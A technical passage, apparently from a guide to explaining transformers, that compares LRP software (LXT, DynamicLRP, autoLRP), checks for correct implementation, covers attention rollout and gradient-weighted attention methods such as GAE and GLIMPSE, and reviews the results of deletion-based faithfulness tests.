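These figures compare LRPx with the explicit version of LXT, so they no longer describe the choice between the two tools. LXT's developers now recommend and maintain only an "efficient" version, which uses modified gradients, a technique they credit to Arras and colleagues. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* still recommends the older code for debugging. The two versions should give the same results, apart from small differences due to ε, but the user obtains them differently. The explicit version starts from the value of the logit and leaves the finished relevance in the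 gradient field, while with the efficient version the user starts from 1 and multiplies the gradient by the embeddings at the end.

The efficient version supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and PyTorch's standard vision transformer. Mixtral and T5, which were both used in the original AttnLRP experiments, have ready-made code only in the explicit version. Anyone who wants to repeat those experiments therefore has to use unmaintained code or write a new patch.

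A patch replaces functions inside Hugging Face's Transformers library, which contains the code for most open-weight models, so updates to the library can break the patch. The package page for LXT 2.1, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists Transformers 4.52.4 and PyTorch 2.6.0 as the tested versions. It also describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use, which commercial users of any LRP tool should look into.

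### DynamicLRP and autoLRP

*Always Keep Your Promises* introduced DynamicLRP in December 2025, which works without patches for individual models. During the forward pass, PyTorch records every operation in a graph so that it can compute gradients later. DynamicLRP goes backward through this graph and applies one of 47 rules at each operation, after relevance has arrived from every later operation that uses its output.

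PyTorch keeps only the values it needs to compute gradients. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch can discard $a$ and $b$, but an LRP rule needs their values to divide the relevance between them. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a "promise", a placeholder for relevance that it cannot compute yet, and continues backward through the graph. Suppose $a$ is a transposed copy of a tensor $u$ that is still in memory. When the algorithm reaches $u$, it repeats the transpose to recover $a$. Once it has recovered $b$ in the same way, it divides the relevance and applies the postponed rules, so that $u$ receives the correct amount.

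Residual connections can cause a deadlock. One branch of a promise finds its value and waits for the other branch, which cannot continue until the waiting operation has passed its relevance down. The algorithm breaks the cycle by letting promises proceed before all the relevance has arrived. The search path is always the same for a given architecture, so later runs can reuse it.

Across 15 models for text, images and audio, DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,464 of 31,465 operations. This is strong evidence that the approach carries over to new architectures, but it doesn't show that the rules are good. For additions, DynamicLRP divides relevance in proportion to absolute values. If a residual connection adds −2 to 3, the ε-rule assigns 3 and −2 times the incoming relevance, while DynamicLRP assigns 0.6 and 0.4. Using absolute values prevents very large scores when terms nearly cancel, but it gives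 positive credit to a term that lowered the result, which Bach and colleagues warned about.

The published tests therefore compare different rules as well as different software. The first three rows below give the area between two perturbation curves, and the last two give the share of questions for which the top-scoring token was in the answer. Higher values are better in all five rows.

| Test | AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
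|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, small images | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, movie reviews | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, model's own answer | 0.805 | 0.986 |
| BERT, correct answer | 0.517 | 0.579 |

The paper attributes the Llama results to DynamicLRP spreading relevance over more tokens, which rank-based tests penalize. That may be true, but a method that ranks tokens less well is worse for finding the most important ones. A maintained AttnLRP patch is therefore the better choice for a Llama model, and DynamicLRP is most useful for architectures that have no patch.

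autoLRP, a PyTorch package from 2026, also works on the recorded graph, but it saves the values it needs during the forward pass instead of recovering them later. It has settings for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP. It also stops with an error if an operation has no rule, whereas a faulty patch can fail without any warning.

### Testing the implementation

The first test is to run the same prompt before and after the patch and compare the logits, which should agree up to rounding. This catches mistakes in rewritten layers. For example, the sample code for RMSNorm in LXT's instructions for adding new models subtracts the mean, which RMSNorm does not do. Copying it into a Llama model would change the predictions.

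The second test is to compare the relevances before and after the patch. If they are identical, the new code never ran.

A third test uses the two-token attention example from the earlier sections, with a query of 1, keys of $\ln 3$ and 0, and values of 4 and 2. The sum of the query, key and value relevances shows which rule the code applies.

| Sum | What the code does |
|---|---|
| 1.96 | AttnLRP, correctly |
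| 2.16 | Misses the halving at the query-key product |
| 3.50 | CP-LRP, correctly |
| 3.91 | Misses the halving at the product of weights and values |
| 4.32 | Plain gradient × input |

To test the whole model, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero, including those in LayerNorm, and checking that the token scores add up to the logit. This makes the predictions meaningless, but the test only checks the arithmetic. With the attention weights, gates, activation ratios and normalization scales detached, a model without biases is a linear function of its input vectors, so CP-LRP's scores must add up to the logit, apart from rounding error.

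For BERT and GPT-2, which add position vectors to the token embeddings, the test has to use the relevance at the sum of all the embeddings. Otherwise it omits the positional share that *Revisiting LRP* describes. Rotary encodings do not cause this problem.

AttnLRP fails this test even when the code is right, because the softmax constants absorb relevance. We can still balance the account by measuring the loss at every softmax:

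$$\text{absorbed} = \sum_j a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} - \sum_k s_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_k}.$$

In a model without biases, the token scores plus the relevance absorbed across all rows, heads and layers should equal the logit. In the two-token example, 1.956 + 1.544 = 3.5. The calculation has to skip masked tokens, whose attention logits may be minus infinity, because infinity times a gradient of zero is undefined.

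If a total is wrong, comparing the sums of activation × gradient after successive blocks shows where the error begins. With AttnLRP, the comparison has to include the relevance the softmaxes have absorbed up to that point.

### When the scores look wrong

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Sum near zero for every prompt | The scale of the final normalization is not detached |
| Scores that grow by orders of magnitude toward the input | A gate without halving, or in explicit code a missed addition or a division by a value near zero |
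| Different scores on each run | Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is active |
| No gradient at the embeddings | The embedding weights still require gradients, so PyTorch does not store one for the looked-up vectors |
| All signs look reversed | The explained logit is negative |

The final normalization matters most because all the relevance passes through it. Missing a normalization inside a block removes only the relevance that passes through that sublayer, so the total can look plausible even when the ranking is wrong.

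Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, are a common reason for a patch to have no effect. They compute the query-key product, the softmax and the weighted sum in a single call, so if the model uses one, changes to the ordinary attention function never run. The predictions are the same either way. For AttnLRP, LXT halves the gradients of the queries and keys before the call and the gradient of the output after it, which has the same effect as halving at each product. For CP-LRP, detaching the queries and keys before the call is enough, because the attention weights then depend only on constants. Alternatively, the model can be loaded with unfused attention, which is slower but also exposes the attention weights for the softmax test. autoLRP replaces fused attention with separate operations automatically.

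Relevance concentrated on the first token is harder to diagnose. LXT's developers list it as a known problem for Qwen 3 without giving a cause. Correct code can also produce it, since many models use the first token as an attention sink. In the Llama-3.2-1B examples from Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the start-of-text marker, while AttnLRP concentrated relevance on the verb's subject. If the tests above pass, explaining the difference between two logits may help, because it cancels whatever the first token contributes equally to both. Deleting the first token is a poor test because it also removes the sink and can disturb attention throughout the model.

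### Time and memory

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the prompt. Removing one token at a time needs a forward pass for each token plus one for the original prompt, so a 512-token prompt needs 513 passes. With parameter gradients turned off, a backward pass through the linear layers takes about as much computation as a forward pass. LRP therefore does roughly 250 times less computation for this prompt.

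LRP's computational advantage over perturbation methods is greater when explaining a model's internal layers. Achtibat and colleagues point out that perturbation methods have to treat each layer separately, whereas a single backward pass gives the relevance in all of them. The advantage shrinks when many outputs need explaining, because LRP needs a new backward pass for each score, while each perturbed forward pass shows how removing a token affects every logit.

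A backward pass uses more memory than perturbation because it needs every layer's activations, while perturbation can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them, which adds a second forward pass. With 64 layers, storing every eighth layer and recomputing eight layers at a time keeps about 16 layers' worth of activations in memory instead of 64. This is why LXT's stated memory requirement grows with the square root of the number of layers.

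The LXT page also lists the amount of computation as constant in the number of layers. This can only refer to the number of passes, since each pass takes longer in a deeper model.

Hugging Face models have to be in training mode to use checkpointing. Training mode normally turns dropout on, so LXT's patch sets the dropout rate to zero. Anyone who patches a model by hand has to do the same.

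## Combining attention maps with relevance and gradients

In LRP, an attention map is one of many stages between the output score and the input. Another family of methods builds the whole explanation from attention maps. These methods adjust each layer's map, multiply the maps together and read the relevance scores from one row of the result. In a classifier, this is usually the row of the classification token, a special token whose final vector goes to the output layer.

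### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the simplest version, attention rollout. It averages the maps of all heads in layer $l$ into a single map $A_l$. To represent the residual connection, it adds the identity matrix and halves the sum, so that every row still adds up to 1. It then multiplies the layers, with the last layer on the left:

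$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1.$$

The table gives this calculation for two tokens and two layers. Each pair of numbers shows how much a token draws from tokens 1 and 2.

| | Attention only | With the residual path |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, token 1 | [0.9, 0.1] | [0.95, 0.05] |
| Layer 1, token 2 | [0.5, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.75] |
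| Layer 2, token 1 | [0.6, 0.4] | [0.8, 0.2] |
| Layer 2, token 2 | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.1, 0.9] |
| Product, token 1 | [0.74, 0.26] | [0.81, 0.19] |
| Product, token 2 | [0.58, 0.42] | [0.32, 0.68] |

The 0.81 is the sum of two paths from token 1 back to itself, 0.8 × 0.95 directly and 0.2 × 0.25 through token 2. Including the residual path changes token 2's apparent main source from token 1 to token 2 itself. The even split between attention and residual is an assumption, since the real proportions depend on the vectors the model adds together.

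Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights. However, the correlation with the first layer's weights was 0.69, so multiplying the maps was only slightly better than using that layer alone. On a DistilBERT sentiment model, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for last-layer attention.

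The same paper proposes attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. Attention flow did about as well as rollout on the verb task, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and few later studies use it.

Rollout needs a correction in models that predict the next token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so more attention paths lead to the first tokens. With three tokens and two layers, if every token attends evenly to all the tokens visible to it, rollout gives the last token's row as 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. Token 1 scores higher than token 2 even though every head weights the two equally when both are visible. Abnar and Zuidema recommend first normalizing for the number of visible tokens.

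### Weighting the maps by relevance and gradients

Rollout gives the same map for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* changed this by replacing the attention weights with a quantity that depends on the explained score. Later papers call the method Transformer Attribution. It runs LRP down to the attention weights, with rules that can be unstable, and multiplies each weight's relevance $R_l$ by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. It then discards negative products, averages over heads and rolls out:

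$$\bar{A}_l = I + \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot R_l)^+\big], \qquad C = \bar{A}_L\,\bar{A}_{L-1}\cdots\bar{A}_1.$$

The paper numbers its blocks from the output down, so anyone who numbers them from the input has to reverse the printed product.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then dropped the relevance and used the attention weights themselves:

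$$\bar{A}_l = \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot A_l)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R.$$

Since $R + \bar{A}_l R = (I + \bar{A}_l)R$, this is still a rollout. The method is often called GAE, for generic attention explainability. It needs only the attention maps and their gradients, whereas Transformer Attribution needs an LRP rule for every layer.

Both papers tested the ViT-Base vision transformer on ImageNet, removing 10 to 90 percent of each image and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. Grad-CAM, an older method for image classifiers, weights the features of one late layer by their gradients.

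| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Rollout scored close to the newer methods when the least relevant parts were removed first. In an ablation of Transformer Attribution, the last block's weighted map scored 18.01 and 52.43 without rollout. Most of the method's performance therefore came from the weighting, and multiplying the maps across layers improved it by 1 to 2 points.

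Chefer and colleagues concluded from the small gap between the two methods that LRP is unnecessary. The conclusion holds for the LRP rules they had, which predate both CP-LRP and AttnLRP. It also overlooks how close GAE is to LRP. The attention output is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, so the gradient with respect to one attention weight is the dot product of a value and the gradient at the output. Multiplying by the weight gives

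$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,v_j\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}.$$

This is the relevance that gradient × input sends from $o_i$ to the value of token $j$. In the two-token example from the earlier sections, it gives 3 and 0.5, the same as CP-LRP. So GAE takes the values into account, unlike rollout. In a full model, GAE and CP-LRP differ because GAE's gradients have passed through ordinary normalization layers, and because GAE filters the products and multiplies them across layers, while CP-LRP does neither.

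### Cross-attention

In some models, tokens of one kind attend to tokens of another kind, such as the words of a question to the regions of an image. GAE keeps a separate matrix for each pairing. Let $s$ stand for the tokens that supply the queries and $q$ for those that supply the keys and values. $R^{ss}$ and $R^{qq}$ start as identity matrices, and $R^{sq}$ and $R^{qs}$ start at zero. When the $s$ tokens attend to one another, both of their matrices change:

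$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar{A}R^{sq}.$$

When they attend to the $q$ tokens, the updates are

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar{R}^{ss})^\top\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A}R^{qs}.$$

The last rule covers information that returns to its source. If a word attends to an image region that already contains information from other words, those words receive relevance too. The bar over $R^{ss}$ and $R^{qq}$ means that each row, excluding the identity, is rescaled to sum to 1. Gradients tend to make the accumulated scores small, so without the rescaling the identity would dominate them.

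Chefer and colleagues tested these rules on DETR, an object detector, by turning its maps into object masks for 5,000 photographs. Average precision was 13.1 for GAE, 7.2 for Transformer Attribution and 0.1 for rollout. All three scores are low, even though the test required an overlap of only 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 and excluded small objects. Transformer Attribution had no rules for cross-attention and used only the last cross-attention map, so the gap between it and GAE mostly shows that cross-attention needs its own rules.

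### What the positive filter removes

In the rollout example, token 1 in layer 2 has attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the gradients for these weights are 1 and −1. The products are 0.6 and −0.4, and the filter sets the negative one to 0. If the gradients come from values of 1 and −1, the head's output is 0.2, and deleting the second token would raise it to 1. Yet the map gives the second token the same score as a token with an attention weight of 0.

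GAE sets negative contributions to zero in each head before averaging across heads, which can also assign relevance to a token whose contributions cancel out. If a token contributes 0.3 through one head and −0.3 through another, its net effect through the two heads is zero, but GAE's average is 0.15.

Removing the filter alone doesn't fix this, because the gradient at layer 1 already includes the effect of later layers on the score. Multiplying the maps of layers 1 and 2 therefore counts the effect of layer 2 twice. With signed maps, a link of −0.4 in layer 2 and one of −0.5 in layer 1 multiply to +0.2, so two links that each lower the score combine into a positive contribution.

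Double counting is also why the scores do not add up to the output. They do not even keep their ranking when the logits change scale. If every logit grows by a factor $c$, so do the gradients, and two layers with weighted maps $G_1$ and $G_2$ give

$$(I + cG_2)(I + cG_1) = I + c\,(G_1 + G_2) + c^2\,G_2G_1.$$

The result is nearly a sum of single-layer maps when the entries are small, but paths through both layers dominate when the entries are large. LRP does not have this problem, because multiplying the score by $c$ multiplies every relevance by $c$.

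These methods also give no scores for feed-forward neurons, because an attention map has entries only for pairs of tokens. Feed-forward layers affect the scores indirectly, by changing the token vectors from which later layers compute attention maps and, in GAE, by changing the gradients.

### Why people still use these methods

Rollout needs a forward pass and a few matrix products. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps it because it involves no gradient and the attention maps it combines are part of the computation that produced the prediction. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tunes vision transformers to attend where people look. Rollout suits this because it covers all layers and, being differentiable, can be part of the training objective.

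Gradient-weighted maps add information about the class. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies rollout to photographs of birds to show the general focus of attention, and a gradient-weighted version to show the focus for the predicted species. The other main use is in models that combine images and text. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts the gradient-weighted method to selected words of a generated answer, arguing that rollout would give the same map for every word. Raw attention weights are also a poor guide in these models. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between how much a head attends to the image and how much it matters for the output.

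Before 2025, researchers mostly varied which attention heads they included. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, could not find one best way to combine heads and layers, so they generated every combination and, for each input, kept the one that scored best on a faithfulness test. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads gives 784 candidates. They also tried omitting the softmax to obtain negative scores. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, kept only heads that track grammatical relations or fixed positions, then applied Transformer Attribution. They selected these heads using statistics over a dataset, so a head outside the two groups receives no relevance even when it determines a particular prediction.

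### Successors for image classifiers

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (DAP; Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) puts the class information into rollout itself. DAP computes a Grad-CAM score $d_j$ between 0 and 1 for each patch, multiplies every link between tokens $i$ and $j$ by $d_i d_j$, and rescales each row to sum to 1. The rescaling cancels $d_i$, which is the same across a row, so the method only sends less weight to patches with low Grad-CAM scores.

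The class sensitivity score compares each method's maps for the model's two highest-scoring classes. A score of 0 means that both maps rank the patches identically. The deletion and insertion columns give the area under the model's confidence curve as patches are removed or added, starting with the highest-scoring. The results cover 800 ImageNet images and two sizes of vision transformer.

| Method | Class sensitivity (Base / Large) | Deletion, lower is better | Insertion, higher is better |
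|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.397 / 0.564 | 0.654 / 0.694 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.027 / 0.092 | 0.309 / 0.609 | 0.703 / 0.632 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 / 0.355 | 0.248 / 0.383 | 0.748 / 0.795 |
| LeGrad | 0.146 / 0.132 | 0.242 / 0.343 | 0.754 / 0.805 |
| DAP | 0.259 / 0.355 | 0.249 / 0.398 | 0.755 / 0.798 |

Transformer Attribution's maps are only weakly class-specific. The original paper illustrated class-specificity with images of two different objects, but most ImageNet images show only one, and the top two classes are often similar. On the larger model, the method did worse than plain rollout.

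DAP beats both older attention methods here, but it hardly differs from the Grad-CAM scores it starts from. Applying those scores once, after an ordinary rollout, gave a class sensitivity of 0.252 on the Base model, compared with 0.259 for the full method. On the smallest model tested, DAP's deletion and insertion scores were worse than rollout's. LeGrad, which combines attention gradients from all layers, beat DAP on deletion for both models in the table. These results give little evidence that carrying class information through the rollout makes a map more faithful.

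Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, ask why nearly everyone discards negative gradients. They suggest that later papers copied the choice from the first ones, and that unfiltered maps had looked poor. Their method keeps the gradients' signs and otherwise follows GAE. In an image with a zebra and an elephant, their map for "zebra" is positive on the zebra and negative on the elephant, while GAE often leaves some positive score on the elephant.

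The signed maps fail on images with a single object, where they highlight only part of the object or areas of the background. Cui and colleagues explain that the gradient shows where attention would have to move to lower the score, and without a second object, attention has no clear place to move. To remedy this, they paste in an image of another class or explain the difference between two logits.

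The second option produced their most useful result. A model correctly classified an image of a bald eagle that the dataset had labelled "kite". In the map of the difference between the two classes, the eagle's white head appeared as evidence for "kite". They checked the training images and found many bald eagles labelled "kite".

Their deletion test is less informative. It used 5,000 images, each with a zebra pasted beside it. The signed method matched GAE when the most relevant patches were deleted first and clearly beat it when the least relevant were deleted first. The second order removes the zebra first, which eliminates the main competing class and raises accuracy. The test confirms that negative scores mark a competing object, but it did not include ordinary images without one.

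### Successors for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in sentences, so a method has to combine maps for many generated tokens. The depth of these models also causes problems. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) applied several methods to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and compared the maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The deletion and insertion columns cover the top 30 percent of image patches.

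| Map | Rank correlation with human attention | Deletion, lower is better | Insertion, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| GAE, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GAE did worse than raw attention until Shen restricted it to the last 12 layers. GLIMPSE keeps all layers but weights each one by $\alpha_l$, which depends on the size of the layer's gradients and its depth and favours later layers. It also weights heads, and weights each generated token by the model's confidence and the token's connection to the question. Without the preference for later layers, the correlation fell from 0.250 to −0.167.

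The layer weights sum to 1, which keeps the products between layers small. With the update as printed, more than three quarters of what GLIMPSE adds to the identity comes from single-layer maps, so GLIMPSE is closer to a weighted average of layers than to a rollout. Shen did not test CP-LRP or AttnLRP, and the paper wrongly describes AttnLRP as detaching the softmax, which is what CP-LRP does.

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) replaces multiplication with a sum of gradients. At each layer, it applies the model's output layer to the current token's intermediate vector to get an early estimate of the next word's logit. It then takes the gradient of this estimate with respect to that layer's attention map and adds up the results. Later layers do not enter the gradient, so nothing is counted twice, but the method misses what those layers do with the information. It also leaves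 out the attention weights, so a patch can score highly because attending to it *would* raise the logit, even if the model barely attended to it.

The method also uses two filters. One favours heads whose largest gradient falls on the image instead of the text. The other applies the same test to generated words, so "dress" counts for more than "the".

The main test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much the probability of the correct answer drops, where a larger drop is better. On ImageNet with the model BakLLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.1, raw attention 11.5, GAE 11.2 and rollout 6.1. With LLaVA-1.5 the order was the same but the scores were closer, with DEX-AR at 2.31, raw attention at 2.17 and GAE at 2.06. On general questions about images, DEX-AR and GAE tied at 0.93 for LLaVA-1.5. DEX-AR took 0.71 seconds per image, compared with 6.2 for GAE.

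When a model reasons before answering, evidence from the image may reach the answer only through its written reasoning, and a map for the answer token alone would miss that evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scores the direct contribution of every earlier token to every later one, then follows these links back through the reasoning. It adds up paths as rollout does, but across the generated text.

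## Testing faithfulness by deleting tokens and patches

An explanation is faithful if its scores match what the model's output depends on. Researchers often check this by deleting parts of the input. If a heatmap of a film review is faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should soon change the predicted sentiment, while removing the lowest-scoring words should have little effect.

### How the test works

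The tester ranks the tokens or pixels by relevance, replaces them one after another with something neutral, and records the model's output after each replacement. These outputs form a perturbation curve. The area under the curve is in effect the average output along the way. With $N$ inputs, and $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ replacements, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f(x^{(k)}).$$

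Replacing the most relevant inputs first should make the output collapse early and give a small area. Replacing the least relevant first should give a large one. Some studies report a single area, and others report the difference:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{least relevant first}} - A_{\text{most relevant first}}.$$

As an example, take a model that just adds up the contributions of four words, 4, 2, 0 and −1, so that its output is 5. A method that ranks the words correctly produces these curves:

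| Order of removal | Output at each step | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 5, 1, −1, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| Least relevant first | 5, 6, 6, 4, 0 | 4.2 |

The difference is 3.4. Swapping the top two words lowers it to 2.6, reversing the whole ranking gives −3.4, and random rankings average zero.

The test result depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would also give 3.4, even though the last word lowers the output and should have a negative score. The test therefore cannot detect wrong sizes, wrong signs or a failure of conservation unless the error changes the ranking.

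Some studies restore inputs instead of removing them. Restoring words to an empty text, least relevant first, produces the same inputs as removing the most relevant words first, but in reverse. Insertion and deletion are therefore the same test if the tester runs each in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, with the same replacement for missing words.

The term "faithfulness" is also used for other tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists comprehensiveness (the drop after removing the top inputs), sufficiency (the drop after keeping only the top inputs) and a check that the scores add up to the change in output. Any method with exact conservation passes this last check automatically, so the check does not help to choose between such methods.

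### CP-LRP on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues ran two versions of the test. The activation version starts with a text of only "unknown" markers, restores the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The pruning version starts with the full text and replaces tokens with the marker, beginning with those whose scores are closest to zero. It measures the area under the curve of the squared error between the new logits and the original ones.

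The table gives the results for SST-2, a set of short movie reviews.

| Method | Activation, higher is better | Pruning, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.712 | 2.56 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 |
| GAE (gradient-weighted attention) | 0.821 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Frozen attention weights only | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Frozen normalization scale only | 0.907 | 1.78 |
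| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 1.56 |

CP-LRP had the best score in both tests on all nine datasets, which also included tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits. In the activation test, freezing the scale alone gave about 89 percent of CP-LRP's total gain over gradient × input across the nine datasets. Freezing the attention weights alone lowered the score on the longer IMDB reviews from 0.920 to 0.911.

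Freezing the attention weights matters more in the pruning test. On SST-2, freezing the scale lowers the error by 0.32, and also freezing the attention weights lowers it by another 0.22. The two tests probe different parts of the ranking, since activation depends mostly on finding a few decisive words and pruning depends on recognizing words that do not matter.

Pruning also puts methods without negative scores at a disadvantage. GAE discards negative contributions, so a word that counts against the prediction can end up with a score near zero. The test then removes that word early, which changes the logits. Under CP-LRP, the same word has a large negative score, so the test removes it late.

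The attention-based methods were inconsistent across datasets. On IMDB, rollout had a pruning error of 1.04, much better than GAE's 1.63, but on the digits it did worse than a random order, at 115 against 70. Ali and colleagues did not include any perturbation method, so their benchmark shows only that CP-LRP beats other methods based on gradients or attention.

### AtMan and KernelSHAP

Achtibat and colleagues added two perturbation methods to their comparison. The first, *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023), leaves the text intact and reduces the model's attention to one token at a time. It multiplies every attention logit that points to the chosen token by $1 - f$, with $f = 0.9$, in all heads and layers, and measures how much the loss on the target word rises. In the paper's example, the target word after "Ben likes to eat burgers and" is "fries", and suppressing "burgers" raises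 the loss by far the most. The method needs one forward pass per token. For images, where neighbouring patches often carry the same information, it suppresses patches with similar embeddings together.

Deiseroth and colleagues made the suppression mild because masking tokens completely had given them poor results. However, multiplying a logit by 0.1 moves it toward zero without removing the token. In the two-token example from the earlier sections, suppressing token A lowers its logit from 1.10 to 0.11, its weight from 0.75 to 0.53 and the output from 3.5 to 3.05. Suppressing token B changes nothing because its logit is already zero. Suppressing a token with a negative logit would increase the attention it receives.

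KernelSHAP estimates a Shapley value for each input. Computing these values exactly takes far too many forward passes, so KernelSHAP samples random subsets of the inputs, hides the rest, fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, and uses its coefficients as the scores. Achtibat and colleagues divided each image into 100 regions and used 2,000 samples per image. They considered this too computationally demanding for language models, so KernelSHAP appears only in their vision results.

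### AttnLRP against its rivals

In their deletion test, Achtibat and colleagues record the logit and report the difference between the two areas. They replace a token's whole embedding with zeros for text and set pixels to zero for images. They used 3,200 ImageNet images and 4,000 texts for each of two language tasks, in which Llama 2 either classified movie reviews or predicted the next word of a Wikipedia article.

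| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2, reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

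AttnLRP performs best in every column, but its margin varies widely. On the vision transformer, it does only slightly better than CP-LRP when both use the γ-rule. With the ε-rule, CP-LRP does worse than KernelSHAP and slightly worse than GAE. On Llama 2, AttnLRP does much better than CP-LRP in both tasks.

Among the other methods, GAE comes closest to AttnLRP on Wikipedia. AttnLRP outperforms it there only with its rule for gated feed-forward layers, since the version with constant gates scored 9.49, just below GAE. On the reviews, AttnLRP outperformed GAE even with constant gates, scoring 2.09.

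Rollout's −3.49 means that removing its *lowest*-ranked tokens did more damage than removing its highest-ranked ones. A likely cause is the bias toward early tokens that Abnar and Zuidema warned about. In a text of 512 tokens, the next word usually depends heavily on the last few tokens, and uncorrected rollout can rank these below the first ones.

AtMan scores low partly because it explains the target's probability, while the curves record its logit. Achtibat and colleagues tuned AtMan, SmoothGrad and the rollout methods on part of the data, and they also tuned γ for LRP. The comparison is therefore fairer than one that uses default settings for the competitors.

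The two vision curves, taken separately, show why the difference between them is the better measure.

| Method | Average logit, most relevant first | Average logit, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.48 | 7.67 |
| AtMan | 5.57 | 6.27 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.63 | 3.58 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Its ranking here is no better than chance, since the order of removal makes almost no difference. It still beats AtMan in the first column, though it does much worse in the second. This is probably because AtMan scores whole patches, so deleting pixels in its order blanks out one area at a time, while SmoothGrad's order scatters holes over the entire image. Scattered holes do more damage whichever pixels are removed first. Subtracting one curve from the other removes most of this effect, but reporting only the first column would favour scattered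 maps.

### Finding the answer in a passage

For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, Achtibat and colleagues used the two SQuAD v2 measures from the Mixtral ablation, top token and overlap, instead of a deletion test. They applied these measures to questions that the model had answered correctly. Overlap is the number of tokens that both score positively and belong to the answer, divided by the number that do either.

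| Method | Mixtral: top token | Mixtral: overlap | Flan-T5: top token | Flan-T5: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 5% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 56% | 0.35 | 60% | 0.39 |
| GAE | 91% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 86% | 0.83 | 88% | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 50% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 96% | 0.72 | 94% | 0.84 |

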